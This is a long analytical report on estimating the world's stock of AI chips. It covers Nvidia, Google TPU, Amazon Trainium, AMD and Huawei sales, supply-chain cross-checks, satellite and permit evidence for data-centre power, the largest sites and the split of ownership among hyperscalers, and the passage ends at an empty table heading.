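Epoch AI had three kinds of evidence for Blackwell prices. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2024 that a chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, which implies a price of $25,000–32,000 if Nvidia keeps 75–80% of it as gross profit. Estimates for a complete NVL72 rack range from $2.6 million (the bank HSBC) to $3.5 million (SemiAnalysis), or $36,000–49,000 per GPU. Part of the rack price counts as networking revenue and some goes to other suppliers, so Nvidia's compute revenue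 per GPU must be lower. Epoch AI used its judgement to set the GB200 range in the table from this evidence, and calls the range's width "somewhat unprincipled".

Price errors pass straight into the count. The same revenue buys 27% more GB200s at the bottom of that range than at the top.

### Testing the count against Nvidia's statements

Huang said the 4 million Hoppers sold outside China by October 2025 brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip. He also gave a figure for Blackwell, so outsiders can test the revenue method against Nvidia's own numbers.

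Applying the first three steps to every quarter gives Hopper revenue of about $126 billion, roughly 25% more than Huang's figure. At $30,000 a chip, this would be 4.2 million chips, close to the 4 million he gave. At the $25,000 a chip his figures imply, it would be 5 million, which he is unlikely to have rounded down to 4 million.

Epoch AI offers several explanations for the extra $26 billion besides rounding:

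- **Server parts.** Some compute revenue pays for other parts of the servers that Nvidia sells. Epoch AI's source implies that these parts made up less than 10% of data-centre revenue, so they might explain up to about $12 billion of the gap.
- **The L40.** Its sales are hidden in the Hopper total, but one analyst forecast only $2–3 billion of them in 2023.
- **Software and cloud.** If their share of compute revenue were 4 percentage points higher than Epoch AI assumes, that would remove about $5 billion.
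- **Other generations.** Epoch AI may have given too little of the revenue to the A100 or Blackwell, though Nvidia's comments on the split were fairly specific.

None of these is large enough alone to explain the difference, but together they could account for most of it. Epoch AI does not try to resolve the difference and uses prices that fall from about $31,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

The full model compares with Huang's figures as follows:

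| Generation | Epoch AI's model | Huang's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |

Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Each Blackwell package contains two large pieces of silicon, and he counted each piece as a GPU. Under the usual count of one GPU per package, the total is 3 million.

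The Hopper result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI had already used Huang's figure to set its price assumptions. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, its researchers found in January 2026 that their code was using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than they intended. Correcting the mistake pushed the Hopper count above Huang's figure, so they raised their price assumptions, and the count ended up almost where it had started. That was a sensible use of the best evidence available, but it means the Hopper count was almost bound to be close to Huang's figure. Epoch AI describes no such adjustment for Blackwell, so the 15% error is probably a better measure of the method's accuracy.

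Moving revenue from Hoppers to Blackwells would fix only about half of the Blackwell shortfall. Removing the extra 300,000 Hoppers from the estimate would free $8–9 billion, enough for a little over 200,000 Blackwells. Lower prices could also explain the shortfall, but the average Blackwell would have to cost about $33,000 instead of $39,000. The lower figure is at the very bottom of Epoch AI's range for the cheaper of the two main models. Nvidia may also have sold more B100s and B200s than Epoch AI assumes. These are cheaper, so the same revenue would mean more chips, but each has less computing power.

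The two errors partly cancel out when measured in H100e. The model gives about 10.7 million for both generations together, while Huang's numbers give 11.6 million if all the Blackwells he counted are as fast as Epoch AI assumes. Epoch AI's Nvidia total was therefore probably a little too low in October 2025.

Epoch AI's quarterly counts can also be checked against estimates for the H20, which Huang's figures exclude. Reuters reported analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion. Epoch AI's counts add up to 963,000.

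### Google's TPUs

For TPUs, Epoch AI works from the accounts of Broadcom, which handles their physical design and orders them from TSMC.

Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in its 2025 financial year. Its managers have said that custom AI chips make up 65–70% of its AI revenue, which gives about $13 billion for the year. Epoch AI attributes around $12 billion of that to Google. The calculation for 2024 is more certain because Broadcom had only one other large customer for custom chips, Meta. Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board, so Meta had to disclose that it spent $987 million with Broadcom. Subtracting this leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google.

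To turn this spending into a number of chips, Epoch AI estimates what each model costs to make. It adds up the costs of the processor itself, its memory, the packaging that joins them, and smaller parts such as the circuit board. It then adds Broadcom's profit:

price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

A TPUv7 costs $4,600–5,500 to make, and Epoch AI's middle estimate of its price is $12,000. Broadcom's margin on TPUs is uncertain, but Epoch AI assumes it is between 50% and 65%. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at the lower margin and $14,300 at the higher one, so the same revenue could represent 43% more chips at the lower price. Outside estimates of the TPUv7's price vary even more, from $8,000 to $13,000.

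Epoch AI also has to judge which TPU models Broadcom was making in each quarter, and this can matter more than the price. In January 2026 it changed its assumptions after talking to experts, mainly to reflect faster switches to new models. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5%, but its estimate of their combined computing power rose by 36%, because it now assumed that more of them were recent, powerful models.

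The uncertainty is especially large when a chip has just entered production. Epoch AI estimates that Google received 51,000 TPUv7s in July–September 2025, with a 90% interval of 24,000 to 78,000. Its interval for Nvidia's B300 in the same quarter is proportionally much narrower, at 461,000 to 638,000.

A year later, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in a quarter, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. It had shipped almost as many in July–September 2025, about 781,000, but those had the computing power of only 0.8 million H100s. Nearly all of the growth in computing power over the year therefore came from better chips.

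Broadcom's revenue is becoming a less reliable guide to Google's purchases. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's first chip as well as a new TPU, the 8i, so an estimate of Google's spending now has to subtract another large customer's. Google also has an alliance with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, which Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) describes as growing competition for Broadcom. Broadcom's accounts will not include any TPUs that Google gets through MediaTek.

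### Amazon's Trainium and the other designers

The best evidence for Amazon is a single sentence from February 2026, in which the company said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". This could mean that the chips had arrived or that they were already running. Epoch AI treats the figure as the number delivered by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI reached its earlier estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by assuming that the sites in Indiana and Mississippi held about half of them. It now estimates that those sites had about 1 million at the end of 2025, nearly three-quarters of Amazon's stated total. Known sites are good evidence for a minimum number of chips, but the rest of the calculation was largely guesswork, because Epoch AI had to assume what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were at these sites and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used. A revised calculation gives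 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million, so Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that range.

The correction removed about 740,000 H100e from the world total, a little under 4%. It also makes it less likely that researchers have missed a very large Trainium site. Only about 400,000 Trainium2 chips were outside the two known sites at the end of 2025, compared with an estimated 714,000 in Indiana alone.

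A February 2025 forecast by Morgan Stanley fits the lower total. The bank expected TSMC to produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year, and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had received about 300,000 in 2024.

Estimates of the number of older Amazon chips conflict far more. Omdia's figure for Amazon's deployments in 2024 implies roughly a million, while SemiAnalysis's production data suggest about 200,000. Each has about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power, so even a million would provide only around a fifth of the total from all Amazon's chips. Epoch AI leaves out the newer Trainium3, which Amazon began offering in December 2025, because there is too little evidence of how many Amazon had.

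AMD said its AI GPUs brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. To estimate how many chips it sold, Epoch AI divides this by estimated prices, such as $10,000–15,000 for the MI300X, AMD's main AI chip that year. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on analysts' production estimates.

### Counting from the supply chain

Analysts can also count chips from the factory side. TSMC makes the processor for an AI chip on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. It then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a process called CoWoS, which uses wafers of its own. Very few companies can supply the packaging or the memory, so their output limits the number of AI chips. An analyst who knows how many packaging wafers TSMC has set aside for a designer can estimate its production:

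finished chips = packaging wafers × chips per wafer × share that come out working

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, but industry estimates put it at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. The number of chips per wafer also changes as designs grow. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes a Broadcom design that can hold more than 6,000 square millimetres of silicon, compared with a limit of about 2,500 for conventional packages.

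Epoch AI works out how many wafers and how much memory were needed to make the chips in its sales-based counts, then compares the results with other firms' estimates. The bank JP Morgan and the research firm Global Semi Research have estimated how many packaging wafers each chip designer used, and TrendForce has estimated each designer's share of spending on high-bandwidth memory.

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Other estimates |
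|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's packaging wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD's packaging wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google's packaging wafers, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google's packaging wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research), 96,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Nvidia's share of memory spending, 2025 | 69% | 68% (TrendForce) |
| Google's share of memory spending, 2025 | 8% | 9% (TrendForce) |
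| AMD's share of memory spending, 2025 | 7% | 10% (TrendForce) |
| Amazon's share of memory spending, 2025 | 6% | 8% (TrendForce) |

Epoch AI's and JP Morgan's figures for Nvidia are very close. This is encouraging because Epoch AI derives its chip counts from revenue, while packaging analysts generally start from the supply side. But JP Morgan has not published its method, so it may use some of the same information as Epoch AI. JP Morgan's much higher figures for Google cover all of Broadcom's custom chips, which could include some made for Meta.

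Component supply also limits how much sales-based counts can understate the true number of chips. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD together used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025 and 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory. If those figures are right, there was only enough memory left for the four to make about 11% more chips of the same kinds. The supply estimates are uncertain, so this check can rule out a count that is half the true number but not one that is 15% too low.

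In particular, it cannot settle the disagreement over Blackwell, because there was enough memory left for the 460,000 extra chips implied by Huang's figure. At $15 per gigabyte, those chips would need $1.3–2 billion of memory, or 4–6% of the 2025 supply.

Counts of production and sales should differ somewhat because TSMC packages a chip about eight weeks before its designer sells it, and some finished chips remain unsold for much longer. Nvidia had to write off 600,000–700,000 H20s when the United States blocked their export in April 2025, and Reuters reported that it had 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of the year. Together, these unsold chips amount to about 800,000 H100e.

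Supply-chain research can also reveal growth before it appears in revenue. SemiAnalysis told its clients in August 2025 that orders for 2026 TPUs had risen sharply, and in September that Anthropic wanted at least a million. Google and Anthropic confirmed the deal in October. SemiAnalysis tells this story to advertise its research and does not mention how often its early signals are wrong.

### The world total

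In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported a total of more than 15 million H100e. The data for Nvidia and Google ended around October 2025, so the total left out most of the last quarter. Adding that quarter and the TPU and Trainium revisions brings the total for the end of 2025 to about 20 million H100e.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Companies had sold about 12 million H100e by June 2025, so at that rate the total would reach about 31 million by mid-2026. Extending the recent trend in quarterly sales gives the same estimate. Companies sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and growth of 2.5-fold a year would add roughly 5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 6 million in the second. Both calculations use Epoch AI's sales data, so their agreement shows that the figures are consistent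 but does not confirm them independently.

Chips designed by Nvidia made up about 66% of total computing power in late 2025. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly data, with Amazon's figure corrected, gives Google about 18%, Amazon and AMD about 6% each, and Huawei about 4%. Nvidia's share by number of chips was lower, about half, because its chips are more powerful than average.

Epoch AI believes that all other chip designers together would add less than 10%. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most were probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Intel hoped to sell 200,000–250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to one H100. Epoch AI doubts that it did, and those sales would have added only about 1% to the world total.

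### How fast is the total growing?

Epoch AI has published several growth rates, and they differ mainly because they cover different periods.

| Period | Growth per year | What is growing |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 (older estimate) | 2.3-fold | All Nvidia chips |
| 2022 to 2025 | 3.3-fold | Computing power sold each quarter |
| 2023 alone | About 6-fold | Computing power sold each quarter |
| 2024 to mid-2026 | 2.5-fold | Computing power sold each quarter |
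| Year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold | All chips sold to date |

Epoch AI calculated the 3.3-fold rate (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) in January 2026 by fitting a single trend to all the quarters since the start of 2022. That period includes the rush to buy H100s after ChatGPT's release, when combined sales of Nvidia and Google chips rose from about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the same quarter a year later.

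Epoch AI's newer rate of 2.5-fold a year leaves out 2023. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth multiplies sales by 37.5, an average of about 3.3-fold a year. The two rates are therefore compatible, and the higher one does not describe recent growth. Epoch AI's older rate of 2.3-fold covers only Nvidia and dates from when Hopper chips made up 77% of the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips.

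If quarterly sales grew 3.3-fold a year, they would be 36 times as large after three years, compared with 16 times at 2.5-fold a year. The lower rate is the better starting point for forecasts because it describes the market after the initial surge.

Growth measured in physical units is slower still. Counterpoint Research expects shipments of servers with custom AI chips, such as TPUs and Trainium, to triple between 2024 and 2027, or grow by about 44% a year. Computing power could still grow much faster, since each new generation of chips is more powerful.

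Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. Rubin has much more computing power per chip than Blackwell, so H100e sales could rise quickly once Rubin deliveries grow, even if Nvidia ships no more chips than before.

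## What can satellites, permits and power data reveal?

Sales records are a good basis for a world total, but they show little about where the chips are. To find out what is running at a particular site, analysts estimate how much power its computers can use, and then how many chips that power could support. They can do this because most AI data centres keep their cooling and power equipment outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

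### Finding and dating a site

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report or another database, and then looks for it in satellite images. Its researchers knew only that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county until they found a large area of newly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they resembled Amazon's in Indiana.

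Cooling units, backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, which stand around the building or on its roof. The generators, usually diesel, form rows along its sides. In the United States, a substation looks from above like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. Chinese substations often have a building over them, so they are harder to recognise.

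Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels about ten metres across, which is enough detail to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of 30 centimetres or less, and analysts usually have to buy such images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

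Satellite images can date construction but not when the chips start running, which Epoch AI estimates from indirect evidence. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) counts the first of the site's eight buildings as operating from late September 2025, partly because cars were neatly parked outside it while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second. In March 2026 the third and fourth buildings looked finished but had fewer cars outside. Oracle said in April that 200 MW was operating at the site, about what two buildings use, so Epoch AI estimated that the next two started operating in late May.

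In September Oracle announced that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 MW, or 103 MW each. The last two, which make up a quarter of the site's listed capacity, are less certain because Oracle gave no date for them. Epoch AI counts them as operating since 1 November because the eighth building looked in March roughly as the third had looked seven months before its estimated opening.

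Gaps between images can also make the figures too low. Epoch AI notes that a site may already have reached 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time new evidence first shows it above 1 GW.

### Permits and other filings

Public documents are most useful for buildings that do not exist yet. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the generators and their power. Operators often install enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, so the permit is often a good guide to the site's power capacity. At the largest AI sites, however, backup capacity is increasingly well below the peak. Permit applications may also contain blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Tax agreements with local governments can also help; Epoch AI used one in its research on the Goodnight site in Texas.

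Grid filings show how much power a developer has asked for, which can be much more than it will use in the near term. The regional grid operator MISO was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft demand at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) puts the first two buildings there at 737 MW of IT power, or about 880 MW of facility power, and estimates that the second will not open until February 2027.

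In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) dismiss 311 GW of this as "phantom" demand in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, tracks data centres commercially.

Filings can also reveal delays. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would hand over its Stargate site in New Mexico in the first half of 2027. The site needs a new gas pipeline, and Knuhtsen and colleagues found in official records that the state had refused a route across its land and that federal regulators had opened a full review. The researchers now expect the first power in 2029. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still projected that the whole 1,750 MW site would be finished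 in 2028.

### From fans to megawatts

The cooling equipment has to remove the heat from the computers, so it is a guide to a site's IT power. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
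- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the equipment must also remove.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, which get rid of heat by evaporating water. Each has two fans 5.5 metres across, and from this the model predicts a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gives the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons a minute equals one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat:

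- 144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons
- 48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, which is good evidence that the model can estimate a tower's capacity from its fans. The comparison does not test the next step, estimating IT power from cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists 79 MW of IT power per building, less than 40% of that cooling capacity, and does not explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers, or left room for chips that need more power.

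The model can be badly wrong if analysts mistake one kind of cooling for another. At Fairwater in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook large fans for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW for a single building, which was unrealistic for its size. The fans were part of a dry system, which evaporates no water and removes much less heat per fan. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft uses 172 fans there, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across. Epoch AI now puts the building at 369 MW of IT power. If all the fans serve that building, each supports about 2 MW, compared with 15 MW of cooling per fan at Omaha.

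In *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025), Epoch AI forecast about a gigawatt for each of four buildings, though it warned that these estimates were more speculative than usual. The current figure for the first building is about 440 MW of facility power, less than half the forecast. Microsoft's subsequent redesign of the later buildings cannot explain the error, because the first one already looked almost finished when Epoch AI made the forecast.

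### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI converts power into a number of chips with another formula:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other parts of each server, and the IT overhead covers shared equipment such as network switches. With both included, each GPU needs 2,080 watts, so a 103 MW building at Abilene can run about 50,000 GB200-generation GPUs, equivalent to about 127,000 H100s.

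Crusoe had published the number of GPUs planned for Abilene, but most owners don't publish such figures. When they don't, Epoch AI assumes that a building contains the types of chip its owner was buying about three months before it opened. For example, it assumes that a Google building that opened in early 2026 contains a mix of TPU v6e and TPUv7 chips.

The assumption has a very large effect. Epoch AI gives every building at Omaha the same IT power, but its estimates of their computing power differ tenfold:

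| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

Satellite images cannot show which chips a data centre contains, so a wrong guess may go unnoticed for a long time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records a correction to the estimates for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China. In November 2026 the site's estimated electrical power fell by only 1%, but its estimated computing power fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents because Epoch AI had changed the assumed mix of chips.

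### How large are the errors?

Epoch AI has six estimates of the facility power of each building at Abilene, drawn from sources that include direct reports and its own cooling and chip models. The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. For all eight buildings, the range is 1.1 to 1.5 GW, and the preferred figure is about 1.2 GW. Oracle's statement in September matched the IT power that Crusoe had reported earlier. Because the two companies are partners in the project, the match is evidence that they built what they planned, but it is not an independent measurement.

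Confusing facility power with IT power would cause a larger error than choosing the wrong source. With four buildings running, Abilene had about 590 MW of facility power, 412 MW of IT power and 509,000 H100e. Treating the 590 MW as IT power gives 864,000 H100e per gigawatt, while the correct ratio is about 1.24 million, close to what the chips' specifications imply. This mistake would reduce the estimate of what $100 billion of capex buys from about 3.2 million H100e to 2.3 million.

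Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its model was almost exactly right in both. In other cases it compared the model with less direct evidence, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the predictions were 77% to 118% of those reference values. That range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the reference data. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it.

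Epoch AI's overall error range puts 80% of its IT power figures within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 100 MW has a four-in-five chance of being between 71 and 140 MW. About 20 of the 99 sites in the database probably have larger errors.

Estimates of a site's capacity may need revision even when several sources agree. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) compared three kinds of evidence in August. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines about 900 MW. SpaceX's S-1 filing, the document a company submits before it first sells shares to the public, implied at least 830 MW for the servers, or 946 MW with shared equipment. But Epoch AI classed its late-November increase to 1,246 MW as a revision rather than new construction. Its count of B300 chips rose from 330,000 to 474,700. This may be partly because the filing had given only minimum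 figures for the latest expansion.

Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* separately counts nearly 60 turbines across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, using satellite images that Cleanview commissioned. It puts their combined capacity at 1.5 GW, which is broadly compatible with Epoch AI's August figure because the turbines must also power the cooling and help supply the older site.

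### Other satellite studies

One of the two sites that the Federation of American Scientists studied in detail is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, developed by the Emirati company Khazna. In October 2024, Khazna announced that the centre would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 it said that the steel structures were complete, but a satellite image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel appeared to be nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". By April it had moved the completion of the first phase to December 2026.

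The other site was Colossus 1 in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacity of one substation, 150 MW, and the study inferred the same for another of similar size. The utility's later statements supported this and put the site's total supply at 300 MW. Epoch AI's cooling calculations gave 200 to 500 MW, which includes the correct figure but is too wide to be much use alone. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's database and took the cooling estimate from it, so the study is not an independent test of Epoch AI's cooling model.

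The study also shows how outsiders can check a site against its permits. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1 in April 2025. xAI's permits covered only 15 at the time, according to the study. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines.

The paper concludes that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site, but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch or measuring the computing inside them. This is more cautious than Epoch AI's practice might suggest, but Epoch AI's discovery in Mississippi is consistent with it, because the search began with the name of a county.

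SemiAnalysis has its own images and model, which makes it a more independent source, but it sells the results and outsiders cannot check most of them. One public example is a New Jersey site that the developer DataOne is building for Nebius, a neocloud. DataOne had planned to have 100 MW ready by the end of 2025, but a mid-December image showed that workers were still installing the second batch of chillers, so SemiAnalysis concluded that only about 25 MW was running.

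Analysts with satellite images still disagree about how many sites are late. Axios reported Sightline's finding that up to 11 GW of capacity due in 2026 showed no signs of construction. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes similar warnings from the satellite-data firm SynMax, though the companies deny them. Knuhtsen and colleagues respond that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more capacity under construction than the 5 GW Sightline counted for the whole United States. Their forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months.

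Much of this dispute is about which projects to count. Sightline's figures include speculative projects that SemiAnalysis never expected to open in 2026. That objection is weaker against SynMax, whose late sites include projects for Microsoft and OpenAI. But SynMax counts a site as late if it will miss its deadline by more than three months, and many such delays could have little effect on the year's total capacity.

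The academic study *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) checked more sites, comparing records of 403 American data centres with satellite images. It covers hyperscale data centres of every kind, so it cannot be used to count AI chips.

### What stays out of sight

Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover these buildings, so estimates of their capacity have to use other evidence. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips need more power in less space.

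Small sites are hard to recognise too. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site with 10,000 H100e gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs large outdoor cooling equipment, but that one with 1,000 H100e does not need cooling towers. In a test the paper describes, an automatic image classifier missed four data centres, all below 10 MW.

Finding a data centre does not prove that it runs AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI sites from other data centres. The images also cannot identify the tenant.

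Ordinary images also cannot show how busy the chips are. Thermal images may help, because chips in use give off heat day and night. SatVu (2025) published a thermal satellite image with 3.5-metre resolution that it says shows activity inside a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. However, the site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, and heat alone does not distinguish mining from AI.

Detailed power measurements could help show whether a data centre is training an AI model. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and pausing to exchange results, so their power use can rise and fall about once a second, dropping by around 30% at each pause. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a way to detect this pattern, but the tests used simulated data because operators keep measurements of whole sites private. The method's false-alarm rate at a real data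 centre is therefore unknown.

### The largest site

Colossus 2 is now the largest known AI data centre by both power and computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. The table shows the five with the most computing power at the end of November 2026.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e |
| Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |
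| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 H100e |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e |

The ranking below first place could easily change. If Abilene's last two buildings were not yet running, the site would have 764,000 H100e and fall from second to fifth.

Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the computing power of the largest site had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling about every seven months. It rose from about 80,000 H100e at a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, to 760,000 at Prometheus. The calculation uses only ten data points, all of them estimates. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, most of the resulting growth rates were between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

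The trend is more certain than which site held the record at any given time. Epoch AI's June list showed Prometheus as the record-holder in May, with 760,000 H100e, but Epoch's database later put the site at only 536,000 until the end of November. On the newer figures, Prometheus probably did not hold the record in May.

Extending the trend line to early December 2026 gives about 1.47 million H100e, almost exactly the current figure for Colossus 2. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e. In June, it expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion to then bring the record back to its earlier trend by early 2028.

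## Who owns the chips, and who uses them?

Based on chip sellers' accounts, the world had an estimated total of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, but sellers rarely name their customers. Epoch AI therefore estimates how much of Nvidia's revenue came from each large buyer and divides Nvidia's chips accordingly. Google's and Amazon's own chips are easier to assign, because until the end of 2025 both companies kept ownership of them and rented them out. Estimating who uses the chips, rather than who owns them, requires other evidence, such as power disclosures and cloud bills.

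### Dividing Nvidia's sales

Nvidia often tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. The share is usually about half, but the group of customers it covers has changed. Until mid-2025 it covered "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Their share was about 45% in the quarter to July 2024 and about 50% a year later. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia reported slightly over 50% for its five largest hyperscaler customers, which include Meta. Meta had accounted for about 13% of the revenue, so the five companies' combined share probably fell from around 60% to slightly over 50%, even though the reported figure barely changed.

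For individual companies, Epoch AI relies on two outside estimates from 2024 and early 2025 and adjusts them for 2025.

| Company | Share of Nvidia's total revenue (Bloomberg) | Nvidia chips bought in 2024 (Omdia) | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2025 (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 9% |
| Alphabet | 5.6% | 169,000 | 9% |
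| Oracle | – | 125,000 | 7–8% |

Bloomberg's percentages look low partly because Nvidia's total revenue includes products such as gaming chips. Data-centre sales made up about 88% of the total in 2024, so Microsoft's 19% share of all revenue works out to between 21% and 22% of data-centre revenue. Epoch AI raised the shares of Amazon, Google and Oracle for 2025 because the older estimates added up to less than Nvidia's own statements implied.

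Some separate evidence supports these shares. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy about 340,000 Hopper chips that year, which would have been 12.5% of Epoch AI's estimate of Hopper sales. Press reports in January 2025 said that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, or about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year. Customers cancelled or delayed some of those orders when early racks overheated, but the reports make it unlikely that Google and Amazon had largely stopped buying from Nvidia.

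Oracle's share is less certain because few analysts covered its purchases. A share of 7–8% would mean it bought just over 500,000 H100 equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025. Abilene had about half that amount by September, which is plausible for Oracle's largest project.

A company's share of revenue is slightly lower than its share of chips if it gets a discount. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies do. Epoch AI corrects for this with a formula:

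chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Here *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* is their discount. With a share of 50% and a discount of 10%, the result is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. A hyperscaler that provides 20% of the revenue therefore gets about 21% of the chips. The correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the shares.

AMD's customers are harder to identify. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of the units sold of AMD's main AI chip in 2024, and Microsoft about 30%. Epoch AI extends those shares to 2025, but with a range of 30% to 60% for Meta.

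### The largest owners

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A version of the same analysis in Epoch AI's newsletter puts the share at about two-thirds. The analysis counts chips from the time of sale, so some were not yet running.

| Owner | Computing power, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total | Main chips |
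|---|---|---|---|---|
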